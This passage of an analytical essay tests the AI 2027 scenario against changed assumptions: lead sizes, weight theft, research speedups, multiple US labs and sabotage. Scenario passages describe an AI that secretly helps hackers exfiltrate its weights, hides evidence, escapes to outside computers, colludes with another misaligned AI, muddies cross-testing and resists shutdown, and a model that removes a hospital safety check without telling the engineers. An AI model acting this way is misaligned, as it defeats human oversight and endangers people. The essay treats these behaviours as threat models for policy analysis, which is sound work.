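Dividing 9 by 15 gives a strength of about 0.6. A 1% improvement then leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. So a loop of this strength would eventually multiply the progress that comes from chips and people by about 2.5, but it couldn't keep progress going without them.

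The threshold of 15% a point is high. The best score on the index rises by about 15 points a year, so each year of progress would have to make research eight times as productive to meet it, compared with 3.6 times at 9% a point.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation tentative and the uncertainty vast. They think the 9% has been rising lately, so the loop could cross the threshold soon. But the 9% may be too high because it comes from engineers, who still have to wait for experiments to finish even if they write code three times as fast. By one estimate they cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model. They found no public data on how much compute the companies use to run AI models as researchers, which the test needs as an input.

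### How far could better software go by itself?

If chips are the limit, the question is how much researchers could gain from better algorithms on the chips they already have. Algorithms have improved quickly so far. Cunningham and colleagues note that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. For recent models, estimates of the yearly gain range from a factor of 3 for the first stage of training to 10 for the whole process.

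But companies were adding chips and researchers all that time. Cunningham and colleagues review studies of past software progress, which conclude that the progress would not have sustained itself without these additions or some further feedback loop. AI systems that do research might now supply that loop. Whether they could do so without more chips depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Two economists tried to measure this from how AI companies responded to changes in the prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

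The gains might also come quickly and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls only to 50.5% of what it was, because the other process still needs as much as before. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast.

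*AI 2027* also allows for a ceiling. In its example of a 100-fold speedup, the compute needed for training halves five to ten times, a 32-fold to roughly 1,000-fold reduction. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.2-fold a year, so this progress would equal roughly two and a half to five years of compute growth, arriving within weeks or months.

A burst of that size would make a lead of a few months very valuable until the rival had its own. Once the rival reached the same ceiling, the lead would again depend mostly on chips.

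In a slower feedback loop, better AI earns more money, which companies spend on chips and data to improve their AI further. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening at individual AI companies. This loop affects a race differently from a software burst because buying and installing chips takes time and the follower can see it happening.

### Is *AI 2027* on schedule?

The scenario has OpenBrain's multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026, and Dean puts it at 2 in December. In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of development speed, which fits that schedule if its measure is close to a multiplier. But the scenario has only a small speedup by then. Its multiplier reaches 4 in March 2027, when AIs take over all the coding, and 10 in June.

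Anthropic held back Mythos Preview nine months before OpenBrain holds back Agent-2 in the scenario.

The length of the tasks that AI can complete suggests that *AI 2027*'s dates are too early. The scenario projected that by March 2027 AIs might complete tasks that take a person years, with an 80% success rate. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tests can measure reliably.

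Getting from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings. *AI 2027* cites METR's finding that the horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024, which would bring it to a working year in mid-2028. IFP uses seven months per doubling, close to the average METR found for 2019 to 2024, which would mean 2030. Both dates assume that Mythos Preview was at exactly 16 hours, though it may have been well above that. They are also for a 50% success rate, and the scenario needs 80%, which takes longer. *AI 2027* predicted that the doublings would speed up, and its date of March 2027 is out of reach if they don't.

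A note added to AI 2027 in July 2025, three months after publication, reports that changes to the forecast had moved the median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, with 2027 still a serious possibility. Lifland's median was already 2030 when the scenario came out. Others expect full automation of AI research later than the scenario's date of August 2027. IFP cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that point to 2028. It also cites a simple METR model in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

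At the slow end of *AI 2027*'s range, the step from an AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to one that beats humans at everything is about five times slower than in the scenario and lasts until the end of 2031. A two-month lead would then contain about a fifth as much progress as in the scenario, and a three-month pause for safety would give up about a fifth as much progress.

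## Would the scenarios end differently with a different lead or no theft?

*AI 2027* includes the theft of Agent-2, a two-month lead and an AI takeover, but the takeover may not depend on the theft or the lead. One way to find out is to change one assumption at a time and keep the rest of the story. The most important outcomes are how much pressure the leaders feel to race, whether a treaty becomes more likely, and whether a misaligned AI still takes control. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has published one such variation, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which several American companies are close together. For most of the other changes, the lag formula gives the size of the gap, but the three outcomes are a matter of judgement.

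### Does the takeover need the theft?

If China never got Agent-2, DeepCent would still be six months behind in February 2027. By the lag formula, it would stay six months behind for as long as it moved as fast as OpenBrain did at the same level. Dean's figures fit this pattern up to the end of 2026, when DeepCent has a multiplier of 1.5, the same as OpenBrain had six months earlier. In August 2027, DeepCent would have a multiplier of about 3 instead of 10, and in October it would be where OpenBrain was in April. If its chip shortage made it half as fast as OpenBrain had been at each level, the lag would grow to nine months in August and ten in October.

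A six-month lead would be long enough for the pause that OpenBrain's safety team wants. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain falls back in November to Safer-1, which has a multiplier of 20, a level the company first reached in about mid-July. Without the theft, DeepCent would be at OpenBrain's May level in November, so OpenBrain would still be about two months ahead at its weakest point. The President wouldn't need to take compute from OpenBrain's American rivals to protect the lead.

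By a rough calculation, a longer lead could change the committee's vote. Suppose a member thinks that losing the lead to China would be half as bad as an AI takeover, and that a pause would remove the danger of a takeover. With a two-month lead, a three-month pause almost certainly loses the lead, so the member should vote for it only if the chance of a takeover is above 50%. If a six-month lead cuts the chance of losing it to 10%, the threshold falls to 5%. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, but it could easily persuade someone that the danger is above 5%. Only two of the six members who vote to keep using Agent-4 would have to switch sides to reverse the majority.

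The leaders in AI 2027 might not use a longer lead that way, though. China centralises its AI research in 2026, and AI rises from fifth to second on the White House's list of priorities when OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 in February 2027. Both happen before the theft. In November, China is only one of the committee's reasons for giving Agent-5 more freedom. The committee has also already decided that the AIs are probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since.

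A longer American lead doesn't seem to make a treaty more likely either. In the story, Washington rejects China's approaches when it leads by two months and again when it leads by three, and the two sides still can't agree in the slowdown ending, when their AIs are similar. If China were six months behind, it would want a treaty even more but have less to offer. It might also be more willing to fight, since it considers war in the slowdown ending for fear of an insurmountable American lead.

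If the vote goes the same way, the takeover doesn't need the theft. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at hard tasks and could rarely distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. China plays no part in that. OpenBrain also devotes only 3% of its compute to alignment, according to the AI Futures Project. Without the stolen model, DeepCent would reach Agent-5's level in May 2028 at the earliest. Agent-5 would have a weaker Chinese threat to cite when asking for control of the military, but it would also have no equal to bargain with.

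Even a vote to pause might not be enough. Kokotajlo has since called it a flaw in the slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when the humans shut it down. He thinks Agent-4 would probably find a way to resist. Without a theft, a good outcome would be more likely, mainly because caution would require giving up less, but it wouldn't be guaranteed.

### What if China steals again in the autumn?

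A second theft gets easier in one respect during 2027, because Dean expects better algorithms to make the leading models smaller. He puts OpenBrain's best model at 10 terabytes in April, 8 in August and 5 in December. If limits on outgoing data made 10 terabytes take three months to copy, 8 terabytes would take about two and a half months and 5 terabytes one and a half. DeepCent is two months behind, so an ordinary theft would start to help it only in late autumn, when OpenBrain is close to SL5.

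This assumes that whoever guards the network is loyal to OpenBrain. From September, Agent-4 handles much of the company's cybersecurity. Dean estimates that OpenBrain's best model would have a 4% chance of copying itself out of the data centre in August and a 30% chance in December. It might be even easier for the model to let Chinese hackers copy it.

In the race ending, a theft of Agent-4 in early October would change little for humans. DeepCent would catch up with OpenBrain. If it then progressed half as fast, it would be about one month behind in early December instead of three. Both countries would be using the same misaligned AI or its descendants. In the original story, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 have to negotiate because they have different goals. Two AIs with a common origin might agree more easily.

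The slowdown ending would change much more. OpenBrain needs until January to get back to Agent-4's October level with a safer model. By then, DeepCent would have been using Agent-4 for three months. At half OpenBrain's speed, it would have made the progress that OpenBrain makes in about six weeks of the race ending, enough to reach Agent-5. The United States would have a trustworthy AI after its pause, but China's would be stronger and untrustworthy.

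The second theft encourages a treaty only if Washington notices it. The United States will then have more reason to negotiate, because it can no longer hope to win by moving first. Otherwise, the committee will keep debating a two-month lead that no longer exists.

### What if AI barely speeds up research?

By September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its own development speed. If OpenBrain's multiplier rises to 2 and stays there, and DeepCent still steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's six-month lead before the theft is worth 12 months of human-pace progress. If DeepCent moves at 50% to 80% of OpenBrain's speed after the theft, OpenBrain takes 12 to 30 months to rebuild that lead, compared with less than half a year in the original story.

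These figures may overstate the benefit of theft. A follower can keep up partly because it can copy published ideas, distil released models and avoid experiments that others have shown to be a waste of time. Once DeepCent had caught up, it would lose much of that advantage until it fell behind again. But the gap would still take far longer to reopen than in AI 2027.

The stolen model would also be worth less to China if no model sped up research much, because China waits for Agent-2 in order to speed up its own research. The model would still be valuable as a product and a hacking tool, and stealing it would save China the cost of training one.

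The slower pace would change the October debate more than the size of the lead would. OpenBrain's progress between August and November, which would take human researchers about 19 years, would take nearly ten years at a multiplier of 2. At that rate, a three-month pause would lose six months of human-pace progress, which is hard to describe as giving China "control over the future". Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that even a narrow lead could be decisive if AI progress leads to superintelligence, whereas AI that is uneven and eventually hits limits would still be useful without being "a singular break with history".

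Slow research would also give diplomats more time. In the AI Futures Project scenario, making enough chips to enforce a treaty takes nearly a year. In the original story, humans have about three months between the first warnings about Agent-4 and when they probably lose control. If research were slow, AI would make two years of human-pace progress during a year spent on inspections and new chips, and the AIs would still be recognisably the kind the treaty was meant to limit.

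A misaligned AI would not take control in 2027 under this assumption, since neither Agent-4 nor Agent-5 would exist yet. But the team argues that its plots depend more on how fast AI improves once it can do research than on when this begins, and that much the same events could follow in 2030 or 2035. A delay helps only if people use the time, or if the later acceleration is also slower.

### What if several American companies are a month apart?

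In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has no close American rival. In the later scenario, it is about a month ahead of two other companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, at the start of 2027. This is closer to what happened in 2026, when the leading American company often had a rival only weeks behind. DeepCent is more than six months behind and steals Agent-2, as in *AI 2027*.

Competition pushes the American companies to release their models early. A hospital network uses one of NeuroMorph's models to update the software that dispenses medicine. The model removes a safety check to make the software run faster, and four patients die. The model knew about the risk but didn't tell the engineers. Congress then requires AI companies to give the government their weights for testing, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris takes longer than the others to adopt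 neuralese, a form of internal reasoning that humans can't read, because neuralese makes bad behaviour harder to catch.

In September, OpenBrain's Agent-4 expects the company to discover that it is misaligned, so it helps Chinese hackers steal its weights and hides the evidence. In China, it secretly joins forces with DeepCent's AI, Deep-1, which is also misaligned. When a memo about Agent-4 leaks, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Agent-4 makes the results ambiguous, but the White House shuts it down. By early November, the United States is behind China for the first time.

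The US government sells most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which devotes 20% of its own compute to alignment and control. China has also stopped running Agent-4, but it has escaped to computers around the world. Agent-4 publishes its weights and offers its services to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen accept. In December, an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American research continues.

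The AIs then negotiate. Publicly, the governments agree to a treaty that at first shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute. Under a secret deal, DeepCent's AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. The AIs build a new model, Consensus-1, to enforce both agreements. Humans survive and keep the Earth.

In the later scenario, having several leaders helps because the United States can fall back on Elara-3, which is only slightly less capable and mostly aligned. In AI 2027, shutting down Agent-4 means returning to an older model and rebuilding. Early releases also help in the later scenario, because the hospital deaths prepare the public and the government to take the memo seriously. Steven, the researcher who wrote the later scenario with the team's help, argues that a wider variety of AIs makes both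 aligned and misaligned ones more likely, and is unsure which would win.

Each company, though, is under more pressure to race. A company that is six months ahead of China but one month ahead of its closest American rival can pause for only a month before the rival catches up. Only the government or an agreement between the companies can turn an American lead into time for safety work. Steven gives this pressure little weight because OpenBrain spends so little on alignment in the original story that competition could hardly make it spend less, but real companies that spent more would have more to cut.

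The better ending doesn't prove that several leaders are safer than one, because other assumptions change too. Agent-4 resists its shutdown, alignment is slightly easier, the US government is somewhat more competent, and AIs rely more on persuasion. Steven says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo finds the rapid upheaval followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, although he says such things happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises.

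### Could sabotage protect a short lead?

In the October debate, opponents of a pause say that sabotaging DeepCent would probably require military strikes. Going by Dean's figures, hacking might be enough. In the race ending, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 40% in December, while Chinese ones slow OpenBrain by only 5%.

Suppose that OpenBrain makes no net progress for three months and that DeepCent would otherwise move as fast as OpenBrain did at the same level. The United States must then slow DeepCent by at least a third to stop it from closing a two-month gap in that time. In the slowdown ending, the figure is 25% in December. At that rate DeepCent would catch up after 2.7 months, which fits the story, where the two are level in December. If the figure were 40%, DeepCent would close only 1.8 months of the gap, and OpenBrain would still be just ahead when the pause ended.

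If the committee could count on sabotage causing a 40% slowdown in October, it could therefore risk the pause. But in the slowdown ending, sabotage doesn't reach that level until February 2028, after OpenBrain has better AIs again. OpenBrain's most capable hacker in October is Agent-4, the model it suspects, and relying on Agent-4 to protect the pause would defeat the purpose of pausing its use.

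Attacks might also work well in both directions. An *AI 2027* co-author wrote after publication that the team had assumed, without much confidence, that the two sides' sabotage would roughly cancel out. He thought a larger advantage for attackers could change the story considerably by slowing both countries. Dean's 40% and 5% are far from cancelling out, so the published race ending already depends on American superiority in hacking.

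If each side slowed the other by 40%, a two-month lead would stretch to about 3.3 months, because DeepCent would take longer to make the progress OpenBrain had made before the attacks began. The lead measured in human-pace progress would stay the same. The extra time would help diplomats, but safety researchers would gain less if the attacks also disrupted the computers they use.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy based on effective sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which neither side will start a nuclear war if both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. A long lead is then less useful than Aschenbrenner thinks, because it gives the rival a stronger reason to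 attack. AI 2027 links to this argument in a note about China considering war in December 2027.

Deterrence of this kind works only if each country can see how far the other has got. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that this is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes. In *AI 2027*, for example, each country has lost its last spy in the other's leading project by September, when Agent-4 appears and deterrence would matter most. Large data centres are easy to find, but a satellite photograph doesn't show whether the AIs inside speed up research 10-fold or 50-fold. A government could therefore underestimate its rival and act too late, or overestimate it and attack a project that was no threat.

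In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They expect states to threaten sabotage in any case and want measures that turn this impulse into stable deterrence. They are probably right about the impulse, but a government can fear a rival's lead without knowing when to act.

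Sabotage may also escalate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the strike plans in *AI 2027* as an example of how economic pressure can become hard to distinguish from armed conflict once officials believe that AGI will give one side a decisive edge. In one of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's compute. Taiwan then became even more important, because each month of its chip production was larger relative to the remaining compute. Misaligned AIs can use such conflicts to gain power. In the scenario with several leaders, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally deliberately inflame them.

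### What do games and models add?

A player who described two games of the AI Futures Project's exercise concluded that China has much less leverage to get a treaty than the United States, which has more compute and more international influence. In one game, the US government was competent, very worried about AI and determined to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It couldn't get even economic partners such as Brazil to support a counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the other game, China was competent and worried, the other players behaved as the group expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. China had nothing to offer an American side that was ahead and unwilling to compromise.

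The games suggest that the leader's willingness to stop matters more than the follower's, which is consistent with the two endings of *AI 2027*. But there were only two games, and the second began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Kokotajlo thinks China could have played more aggressively. The exercise also changed the players' attitudes rather than the length of the lead.

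The organisers of another exercise about an AI race between the United States and China have published their lessons from 43 games over about four years. They found that players usually ended up racing, that cooperation was very difficult, and that good outcomes almost always required coordination between players with strong incentives to compete. These lessons are the organisers' reflections, so they can't show how much an extra month of lead would matter.

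Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, comes closer to quantifying how much time for safety work matters. He describes five levels of political will, each with a different amount of time for that work. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most ambitious plan, which involves strong international cooperation and about ten years of heavy investment in safety, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Political will and time change together, so the difference isn't the effect of time alone. Still, his estimates make the few months at stake in *AI 2027* look small.

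A country may also choose caution without a lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. The committee calculation above supports this. If both governments think racing will probably end in a takeover, each has a reason to stop, and who is ahead matters much less.

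### Which policy advice survives?

Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the labs still holds under most of these changes. Better security prevents a second theft. It also protects the lead for longer if research is slow, because a theft would then take years to undo. Even if nobody steals weights, the same measures make it harder to steal algorithmic secrets.

Aschenbrenner's plan to get far ahead and then offer China terms is more fragile. It works only if China can't sabotage the American project in the meantime, the United States acts as one, and American leaders stop racing once they are winning, which the leaders in AI 2027 don't do. Aschenbrenner expected the government to run the project. If several private companies ran separate projects a month apart, each would have only a month before an American rival caught up, even with a two-year lead over China.

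Anthropic describes the present task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage". Neither of its scenarios includes a theft, so its argument doesn't depend on one. If China were 12 months behind and stole the best American model, the lead would fall to almost nothing. If the United States had 11 times as much compute and research speed were proportional to compute, it would need about 13 months to regain the 12-month lead. Chip controls would determine how quickly the lead recovered, but only better security could prevent the loss, and Anthropic's recommendations don't cover weight security.

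Slow research would weaken Anthropic's claim that the next few years are decisive, but not its concern that authoritarian governments would use the best models for repression. If sabotage were effective, a lead of 12 to 24 months would give Beijing more reason to attack.

Both sets of advice also assume that China is racing or soon will be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues instead that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denies that a race to AGI is under way, though it acknowledges that the rhetoric has moved in that direction. If these papers are right, the pressure in these scenarios depends partly on what each government believes about the other, and a public campaign for a longer lead could make those beliefs come true.

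The table applies each change to *AI 2027*. The row on several American leaders follows the published scenario, and the other rows are inferences from the lag formula and the story.

| Change | Lead in October 2027 | Pressure to race | Treaty between governments | Does a misaligned AI take control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | High | None until the AIs arrange one | Yes in the race ending, no in the slowdown ending |
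| No theft | 6 to 10 months over DeepCent | Lower, if leaders are willing to use the lead | Less likely, because China has less to offer | Yes, if the committee keeps using Agent-4 |
| Second theft in early October | None | Higher if Washington notices | More likely if Washington notices | Probably, even if the United States pauses |
| Multipliers stay near 2 | About 2 to 4 months, each worth much less | Lower | More likely, with time to build inspections | Not in 2027 |
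| Several American leaders | 1 month over American rivals at the start of 2027 | Higher for each company | Yes, in December 2027, under threat of war | Partly: humans keep the Earth and a quarter of space |
| Sabotage slows only DeepCent, by 40% | At least 2 months | Lower, because a three-month pause is affordable | Less likely, because China has less to offer | Less likely, if leaders use the time |
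| Sabotage slows both sides by 40% | 2 months, stretching towards 3.3 | Lower if both sides expect attacks to succeed | More likely, but so is war | Later, though conflict gives AIs an opening |
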